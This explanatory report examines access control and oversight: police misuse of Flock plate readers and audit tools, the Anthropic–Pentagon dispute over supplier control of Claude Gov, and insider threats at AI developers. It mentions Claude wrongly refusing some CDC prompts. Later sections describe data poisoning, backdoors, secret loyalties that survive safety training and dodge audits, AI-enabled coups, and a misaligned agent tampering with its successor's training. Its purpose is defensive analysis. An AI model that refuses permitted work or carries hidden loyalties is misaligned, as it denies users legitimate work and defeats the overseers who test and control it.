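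The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, looked up his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter roughly 600 times, often between midnight and 4 am. The former girlfriend found out because he told her, and she asked a court for a restraining order. The judge refused on the grounds that she could not prove continuing abuse. At the time, she could not see the search records that might have helped her. Police arrested the chief in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before trial.

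The reasons these officers typed would have looked like ordinary police work to anyone who checked them. In Milwaukee, prosecutors say an officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner, and entered "investigation" every time, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing several cities over licence plate readers, found in its case against Norfolk, Virginia, that "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026).

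In 2025 Flock introduced filters that block searches whose stated reason contains words linked to immigration or abortion, for states that restrict such searches. Officers got round them by typing "investigation" or "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation. In a letter to the company quoted in Techdirt's *Cops Criticize Flock Safety After It’s Caught Handing Out Access* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden called the filters meaningless when officers enter generic reasons. In December 2025 Flock replaced free text with a required menu of offence types, as announced in *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025). The menu prevents entries like "hehehe", but officers can still select a false offence.

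Authorised users can also run searches for people without access or share their logins with them. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy resigned after running ten unauthorised searches for a colleague who had no access. Savannah police shared their data with more than 1,700 agencies, but not with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband* reports that an officer gave her login to her husband, an ICE agent, and that auditors found 983 searches of 97 plates on her account. He told investigators that every name he ran was an ICE target.

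Savannah police fired the officer for breaching the department's policy on access to police software. Investigators did not find that she had broken Georgia's licence plate law, which lets agencies share the data for law enforcement purposes. Flock made two-step login mandatory for all users in August 2026. This helps protect against stolen passwords, but a user who willingly shares a password can also share the login code.

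### Mountain View's unapproved searchers

Mountain View, California, designed its programme to share plate data with a limited set of outside agencies. The police chief or his deputy had to approve each one, and they approved about 75. California law also bars police from giving plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies.

In January 2026 the police found that two settings had bypassed the list. According to the City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026), the nationwide setting was on for the city's first camera from August to November 2024. The agencies that used it included two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. The city cannot tell whether any of them found a match.

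The statewide setting lasted much longer. It covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras, and the police switched it off on 5 January 2026, about 17 months after the first camera went live. The Mountain View Voice (2026), a local newspaper, found that more than 250 unapproved California agencies had run roughly 600,000 searches in about a year. Most were presumably statewide searches that happened to include Mountain View. The searches broke the city's policy but not necessarily state law, which allows sharing within California.

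The city said the nationwide setting "was turned on by Flock Safety" without police permission. A Flock spokeswoman had previously said that the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). A single click on the administrators' screen could turn either lookup on or off, according to a February Mountain View Voice (2026) article on the police chief's report to the council. Flock could not say who or what had enabled the lookups, because it did not keep the relevant logs when the cameras were installed. It also could not explain how the national lookup had been turned off.

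Other evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the company was responsible for the setting. The national lookup was on from 14 August 2024, the day the first camera went live, which fits a default setting or an installer's choice better than a police officer turning it on later. The police chief said that nobody had mentioned the lookups in training or at any meeting. Flock could also change such settings itself, at least later on. In an email to California agencies, Flock Safety (2026) said it had disabled national lookup for all of them in March 2025, months after it had ended in Mountain View.

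Flock itself had also given federal offices access to the network. Its list of federal users, which the website Have I Been Flocked copied, shows that ATF Louisville had access from August 2022 and ATF Nashville from February 2023, both until mid-2025. Flock maintains that its customers decide who sees their data and that its technology has no hidden back door.

Outsiders could also get data through an approved partner. California's attorney general was suing the El Cajon police for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon was on Mountain View's approved list and had searched its data about 7,000 times in a year. Mountain View removed El Cajon on 30 January 2026, the day the newspaper asked about it. Lisa Femia, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this risk "side door sharing", in which an approved agency runs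 a search on someone else's behalf and passes on the result.

Police Chief Mike Canfield shut off the cameras on 2 February and wrote that the assurances he had given residents did not match how Flock's system worked in practice (Canfield, 2026, *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield*). The council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract.

### Border officers in Illinois

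Flock admitted its part in the problem in Illinois, where state law restricts who may use the state's plate data. According to Capitol News Illinois, Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began an audit after out-of-state police allegedly used Flock to look for a woman who had had an abortion. His staff sampled 12 local police agencies.

An audit by Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could search Illinois cameras. According to the state's August 2025 release, printed in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*, Flock was running a pilot programme with CBP that the company's own leadership did not know about. Giannoulias ordered Flock to shut off CBP's access, and Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide.

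In a statement on 25 August, *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive confirmed the pilots (Langley, 2025). He conceded that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate and that the company had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock says the CBP pilot ran from 9 May to 24 August 2025. 404 Media found that CBP could search more than 80,000 cameras, and one police department told the outlet it hadn't known it was sharing data with CBP.

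Judging by Langley's remedy, a local administrator could share with CBP without deciding to. Flock made "Federal" a separate category of user and promised to stop adding federal users to statewide or nationwide lookup. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a police force that opened its cameras to a lookup was attaching a permission to a role, and Flock decided who belonged to that role. If Flock added CBP, every force in the lookup would start sharing with CBP without any local administrator changing a setting. Neither the state's release nor Langley specified the exact setting, but a cap on local administrators would not have blocked this route.

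The supplier isn't always responsible. A few weeks later, state auditors found that police in Forest Park, near Chicago, were sharing plate data with CBP through a Motorola system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

Outside agencies can account for nearly all the use a city objects to. WYSU's *Columbus police says it will stop using Flock technology if asked* (2026) reported that an audit in Columbus, Ohio, found more than 15,000 immigration-related searches among almost 20 million, and that a Columbus officer had made only one of them. The true number of immigration-related searches may be higher if the auditors relied on the reasons officers had entered.

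### What exposed the cases

Police forces' own reviews missed several of these cases. The table includes three more, one from Covering Katy News' *Katy Police Department strengthens Flock oversight but has no records of audits* and two from the Institute for Justice's database.

| Place | What happened | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | An officer allegedly tracked a partner and the partner's ex | A victim checked the plate on Have I Been Flocked |
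| Katy, Texas | An officer allegedly tracked his ex-wife for five months | Her complaint to the police |
| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | A deputy searched for his ex-fiancée's plate thousands of times | A reporter's inquiry |
| Savannah | An officer lent her login to an ICE agent | Police audits that included Flock's tool |
| Mountain View | Unapproved agencies searched city cameras | A police audit, partly prompted by a newspaper's records request |
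| Illinois | CBP searched local cameras | A state audit |
| Pflugerville, Texas | Hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access | A resident's records request |

Have I Been Flocked collects search logs that governments have released. It can help only people whose plates appear in those logs, and many agencies have released none.

In Katy, an officer allegedly tracked an ex-wife from November 2024 to April 2025. A police policy file dated 25 September 2025 requires random monthly audits and a quarterly audit of every officer. The ex-wife complained in October, and the department has no record of anyone auditing the officer before then. The department pointed out that Flock's current audit tools did not exist at the time.

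Even without them, a supervisor could have counted how many times each officer searched for each plate and sorted the results. An officer who looked up one car hundreds of times would have been near the top of the list. Some high counts are legitimate, as when a detective is hunting a fugitive, so the supervisor would still have had to ask about them.

Mountain View's police did check outside access at random intervals and found no violations, but the chief said the regular audits had concentrated on the city's own officers. The police found the unapproved agencies only in a later "network" audit, and then discovered that the lookups were on. A reviewer who checks individual searches will usually miss a wrong setting if they assume that everyone in the log had permission to search.

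### Audit Assistance and the changes of August 2026

In April 2026 Flock introduced Audit Assistance, software that scans an agency's searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and searches by off-duty officers. It flags them to the agency's own administrator. Using it was optional, and about a third of agencies did.

Flock keeps the exact criteria secret so that officers cannot learn to avoid them. An officer might still avoid them by asking colleagues to run some of the searches. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026), Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Washington Post that agencies should not let the tool replace human audits until there is evidence that it works.

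On 13 August, about a week after the Post's investigation, Langley (2026) announced in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that all law enforcement customers would have to use Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Accounts that the tool flagged for abnormal behaviour would lose access until an administrator reviewed them. Katy's police had already switched on such lockouts in June.

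A lockout can stop a stalker early, but its usefulness depends on how many innocent officers it also locks out. If, for illustration, one in 200 of Flock's 140,000 users misused the system, and the tool flagged 80 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else, it would lock out 560 misusers and about 2,800 innocent users. With about five in six lockouts turning out to be innocent, administrators might soon start approving flagged accounts without much thought.

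Flock will also require a case code for every law enforcement search, an option it had offered since July 2025. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system then flags the search for review. According to Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse*, administrators can override the requirement in some situations. The ACLU objects that officers who made up reasons for their searches can also make up case codes.

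A case code is at least easier to check than the word "investigation", because a case file exists to compare it with. An agency could enforce a rule like the one that would have protected Instagram accounts:

*allow a search for plate p under case c only if p appears in the file for c and the officer is working on c.*

The rule would have blocked a search for an estranged wife under an unrelated drugs case. It would also block some good police work, since detectives often look up a plate to find out whether it belongs in the file. Searches by description would be a problem too, because they have no plate to match. Flock would also need a link to each agency's records. Langley did not mention checking the codes against case files, so an officer may be able to enter a real number from someone else's case.

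Offence filtering will let a city, for example, accept outside searches for a stolen car and refuse those for immigration enforcement. The ACLU replies that the filter depends on what the searching officer enters. A city that shares with hundreds of agencies has no practical way to check whether their entries are truthful.

Flock also cut its recommended storage period for plate scans from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods. Agencies can store scans for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. A new "Evidence Mode" will preserve scans for active investigations. The ACLU called the shorter period a possible step forward, but warned that Evidence Mode might preserve every scan that a search returns. Under a seven-day limit, an officer following someone could still see that person's journeys from the past week, though not older ones,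 and the Braselton chief sometimes searched dozens of times a week.

### Flock's defence and the problem of self-review

In a video about the changes, Langley said of the wave of cases, "Those headlines are not the scandal. They are the success of safeguards working." Flock describes the officers who misuse its system as a small share of its users. Fifty officers would be about one in 2,800 of them.

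The Savannah case partly supports him. Audits with Flock's tool led the city's police force to dismiss six employees, four of whom the Georgia Bureau of Investigation later arrested. Police who misuse a paper file or ask a friend at another agency might leave no record.

However, the fifty officers are only those who were caught or accused, and nobody knows how many misused the system. The ACLU points out that Flock might therefore be catching 95 per cent of violators or 5 per cent. An independent evaluator could partly answer this by running Audit Assistance on old logs that contain proven cases, such as hundreds of searches for one ex-partner, and counting how many it flagged. Flock would not need to publish its criteria. The result would probably overstate how well the tool works, because the proven cases include many of the most blatant ones.

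The agency still decides what to do after a flag. Security Management, a trade magazine whose request to interview a Flock executive was declined by the company, wrote that many of the changes will work only if customers enforce them. FOX 13 News found no requirement for agencies to audit their own use. In some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief, and the Braselton chief's former girlfriend asked, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over Flock searches.

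NIST's rule that staff who manage access should not also manage audits applies to these towns. Flock could send any flag on an administrator's own account to someone outside the agency, but Langley did not announce such an arrangement. He told the Post he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or outside supervision, and he has urged state legislators to require audits of every law enforcement database.

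Outside review also needs a law that makes the misuse it finds punishable. The sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's car several times a day. He resigned, but the state's attorney general brought no charges, saying Idaho does not treat misuse of plate readers as a crime in itself.

### Evidence since August

The requirements for Audit Assistance and case codes take full effect only at the end of December 2026, so there is no record yet of how they work across all of Flock's customers. Neither Flock's July press release about the tool nor Langley's August announcement gave the number of flags or the proportion that turned out to be misuse.

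The Institute for Justice had listed 197 incidents by early September, a count that also includes wrongful stops and errors. More than fifty entries are dated August or September. Ten of those mention an audit, and the Institute does not record what exposed most of the others. The rise in reported cases could come from Audit Assistance, from police chiefs who started checking after the Post's investigation, or from reporters asking more questions. Indiana Public Media's *Michigan City police officer resigns amid investigation into Flock camera searches* (2026) reports that a routine audit in Michigan City, Indiana, in September found that an officer's searches had broken the police department's rules, and that the officer resigned during the investigation.

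Some forces have reduced the number of people who can search. After the Milwaukee case, the city's police revoked most officers' access to Flock, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*. This is a simple form of least privilege, and unlike a case code, it does not depend on what an officer types. Between the start of the year and mid-August, more than 50 agencies or communities cancelled, suspended or rejected a Flock contract or switched off their cameras, according to DeFlock, a campaign group that tracks them.

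Macon County's commissioners ended their contract in July, but the sheriff's office did not fire deputy Jonathan Bean for misusing Flock until October. State investigators are still looking into the case, and Bean declined to comment. The sheriff's office published its search log after several people asked for it. The log shows that Bean made 28 per cent of the county's 13,698 searches. That share does not prove misuse, but anyone at the sheriff's office could have seen it in the log.

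## Claude in the US military, and how much control a supplier keeps

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over what a supplier can still do to an AI model after the military has installed it. Two lawsuits followed, in which Anthropic's executives described under oath which controls the company keeps and which it gives up.

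### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by federal judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

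In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

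Hegseth formalised it on 3 March under two procurement laws. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

The technical case for the designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave most of the company's technical answers.

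### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Michael made his gravest allegation on 17 March, when he declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would remotely alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that Ramasamy swore Anthropic has no back door or remote "kill switch", and that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to change or disable a model. Anthropic also cannot see the prompts that military users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

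The government produced no evidence to the contrary and dropped the allegation. Michael's next declaration, a week later, discussed only model updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". But Ramasamy's answer covers only Anthropic. The Pentagon gets Claude through other companies' platforms, and a company that runs the servers can usually turn them off, so a customer that wants to know who can stop its model has to ask both the host and the developer.

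Michael claimed that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Ramasamy replied that a deployed model does not change unless someone replaces it. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model because it cannot patch the existing one, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test the new model before they approve it. The government then shifted to the risk that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

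Lin pointed out that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. Anthropic therefore cannot change the deployed model without permission, but the Pentagon could still approve a new version without noticing a fault in it. The Pentagon could also refuse all new versions, but it would then have to rely on an ageing model.

The government had a stronger argument about training. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals stay in the model wherever the customer installs it, without further action by Anthropic. The government cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that the CDC considered the limits malicious or even negligent.

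Ramasamy pointed to testing as the safeguard against hidden biases. The Pentagon and its cloud providers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. They should catch frequent refusals, but rare ones are harder to find. If a model wrongly refused one relevant request in 1,000, a test with 500 independent prompts would have about a 60% chance of missing the fault. A behaviour that a developer deliberately hid during training could be even harder to detect.

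Michael also said Anthropic's contract terms claimed an approval role in military decisions. As evidence, he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, denied that the company wanted a veto over tactical decisions. Ramasamy added that the usage policy was purely contractual because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

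All three accounts could be true. A rule that requires a phone call gives Anthropic a veto over officers who obey it, but Anthropic would have no way of knowing if an officer did not call.

The Pentagon's worries grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability or the morality of the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

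Anthropic could also stop doing business with the Pentagon. It said it could then withhold future models but could not switch off those already delivered. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Trump and Hegseth insisted that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon during a transition of up to six months.

The table compares Claude Gov, as Anthropic's sworn statements describe it, with the commercial service.

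| What Anthropic can do | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse tasks | Yes | Yes, but the Pentagon tests each model first |
| Intervene while someone is using it | Yes, through automated safeguards | No |
| Replace the model | Yes, though some customers can choose a version | Only after the government and the cloud provider approve |
| Switch the model off | Yes, as it did with two models in June 2026 | No, but it can decline to supply the next one |

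### The California ruling

Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. The designation she reviewed rested on Section 3252, a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts and hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She saw nothing in the record that gave the Pentagon reason to suspect the company would sabotage its own model.

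Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Officials also acted in ways that did not fit a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Government agencies later held talks with Anthropic about using Mythos.

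The government replied that it had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The government had also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model regardless of the contract. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have spared the company.

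The Pentagon had also skipped steps. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. The law requires it to consider milder measures, but it left no record of doing so. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

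### The appeals court and the dissent

The challenge to the second designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, weighing what it called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

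This designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" as a neutral word. On that reading, a company that trains a model to refuse tasks manipulates it. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority therefore said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the other law.

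The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon reasonably feared that a defence system relying on Claude might fail to engage.

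Katsas used much the same timeline as Lin but reached the opposite conclusion on free speech. In the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 despite the company's advocacy. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when the talks broke down. Lin gave more attention to Michael's memo and its complaints about the press. Katsas's argument explains why the dispute began better than it explains why Hegseth chose so severe a response.

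Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not mean the law to apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Because she found the law did not cover Anthropic, she did not decide the free speech claim.

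The majority's definition is broad, since every developer shapes what its model will and won't do. The Pentagon must still find that a particular product endangers national security, which narrows its power somewhat. Even so, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises that the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

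Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then. Meanwhile, defence contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, but the ruling does not stop other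 federal agencies from using it.

### Supplier control and outside checks

Nobody in this dispute accused a Pentagon administrator of misusing access. Even if the Pentagon vetted everyone who could change Claude's settings, it would still depend on choices Anthropic's staff made during training. It had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the clearance. But a security clearance covers whether a company can be trusted with secrets, and gives little indication of which tasks its model will refuse.

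A customer can reduce this dependence without owning the model. It can require a written list of the refusals the supplier trained into the model, test them on its own scenarios, and keep the old version until the new one passes. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A contract could address that by requiring notice of any new refusal before delivery. These measures would not have settled the dispute over the two existing restrictions, which the Pentagon knew about and rejected.

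The democratic argument for the government's position is that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. A supplier with worse motives could use the same power to block a lawful operation, and soldiers might discover this only when the system failed to respond.

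But a customer free of all supplier limits also loses an outside check. Under "all lawful uses", the Pentagon would be the first to judge whether a use was lawful, and because much of what it does is secret, a court might rule years later or never. A supplier's refusal can prevent a use before it happens, without relying on an insider to speak up. The developer may also know better than the customer where its model fails, as Amodei argued about autonomous weapons.

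Anthropic's contract terms were a weak check of this kind because the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. A trained refusal is a stronger check because users cannot simply ignore it, and it alarmed the appeals court for the same reason. Refusals that the supplier declares openly are the easiest to defend, since the customer can plan around them or buy from someone else.

Kelly Dunbar, Anthropic's lawyer, argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude. Anthropic would then have lost a customer but could still have sold to defence contractors for their Pentagon work. Hegseth had told the company in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If a supplier that refuses a contract term can also lose defence contractors' business, other suppliers have less reason to start raising such concerns.

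## Limiting the people who control the developer

Any organisation that uses a model built by someone else depends, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov, on choices the supplier's staff made in training. The standard advice to developers is to give fewer people access to their models, which reduces leaks and mistakes. But this also concentrates power in the people who keep their access, and it does not restrict whoever decides who gets access.

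### Fewer leaks and fewer witnesses

The risk calculation for Project Glasswing's membership list also applies to a developer's staff. If each person with access again has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model's weights, cutting the number who can copy them from 50 to five would lower the chance of at least one leak from about 39 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Now suppose that a senior person secretly alters how the model is trained. If n people can see the work, and each independently has a probability r of noticing and speaking up, the chance that somebody does is

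*1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.*

This is the same formula as for leaks. With an illustrative r of 5 per cent, a group of 50 would expose the change about 92 per cent of the time, and a group of five about 23 per cent. Colleagues picked by one boss are not independent, so a small hand-picked group would probably expose it less often than that.

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off because stealing a model requires access to the weights, while noticing tampering mostly requires access to the training data, approval records and logs. The developer could therefore give five people access to the weights and let fifty read the records.

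Saltzer and Schroeder asked who can change an access list, and who can change that person's powers. Following those questions up the organization usually leads to the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They also worry about junior engineers, who work directly on training data and weights and attract less attention than executives.

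### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that coups have always needed the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that obstacle by doing their jobs. The paper describes three routes to such a coup.

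A head of state or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. This needs no secrecy, since the systems would openly follow their chain of command.

The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to them. For example, a fleet of military robots could pass its security tests and then carry out a coup after the army deploys it.

A few people at a developer or in government could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, using them for weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over. This would be an extreme form of restricting access. Project Glasswing kept Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to about 200 organisations, which is much safer in this respect than a developer being the only one to use its best model.

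Critics reply that such coups are speculative, and so far they are. Nobody has staged one, and the routes assume AI that can replace whole armies or ministries. This danger is also hard to separate from that of AI acting on its own. One commenter on the accompanying online post noted that a successful coup would be evidence that AI systems do what they are told, since they would have handed power to the person giving the orders. But anyone attempting a coup would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check, so a misaligned system could more easily take power for itself.

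The objection is stronger against some remedies than others. Requiring a second person to approve changes to a model would be worthwhile even if no coup happened, because it also guards against ordinary sabotage and mistakes. The case for more burdensome measures, such as giving outsiders access to training data, depends more on how likely a coup seems.

### Tampering with and without inside access

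Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it work worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion is a consistent political slant, which testers can find by asking the model about politics. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. The worst case is a secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger.

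When Banerjee and Aarne wrote, they thought models were not yet capable of the scheming this would require, but might be soon. Models have become considerably more capable since.

Some of these attacks need access to the developer's systems and some do not.

| Way of changing the model | Inside access | What works against the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Plant text on public websites that developers use for training | Not needed | The text may be filtered out or never chosen |
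| Add bad examples to the private data used in later training | Needed | Logs and data reviews may reveal the change |
| Give approving ratings to slanted answers, where the developer trains on ratings | Not needed | The effect is gradual and hard to control |
| Replace the approved model with a doctored copy | Needed | The copy does not match the approved model's checksum |
| Alter the weights directly and crudely | Needed | Performance drops sharply against saved versions |

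A checksum is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

The threat in the first row is real. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

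Their arithmetic explains why filters alone do not solve this. If a filter catches a share t of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

*250 / (1 − t).*

At t = 99.9 per cent, that is 250,000 documents, or about 287 million tokens (the word fragments that models read). For a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens, this would be about three in every million. The calculation assumes that the result for small models also holds for much larger ones, and that the filter removes nothing harmless, whereas a real one would discard good data too.

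Banerjee and Aarne rate nation states as the most likely attackers. They rate insiders and terrorist organisations as moderately likely, but expect terrorists to succeed less often because they can do little beyond poisoning public data. They think a misaligned AI agent working inside a developer could become a threat as models improve, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. These are their judgements, and they give no numerical probabilities. The categories also overlap, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee or steal an employee's login.

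### Behaviour that arrives with the model

Access rules at deployment limit who may change the system from then on. A behaviour learned in training, like Claude Gov's refusals, is already in the weights, and nobody needs permission to use it. If the supplier's model in the invented benefits office had learned to favour applicants from one political party, cutting the administrators from forty to three would not change that. Nobody would need to edit the system prompt, so the log would contain no sign of the bias.

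A checksum does not help either. It shows that the installed model is identical to the one the developer approved, so if the developer approved a model with a backdoor, the check passes.

Further training may not remove the behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived safety training, and training a model on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour could teach it to hide the backdoor.

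Customers can still limit the damage by narrowing the model's permissions, as they would for any agent. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. The customer treats the model as possibly compromised, restricts it to narrow tasks, and monitors its actions and intermediate reasoning. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. Neither measure would reliably catch bad advice that looks reasonable.

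### Theft and spying by staff

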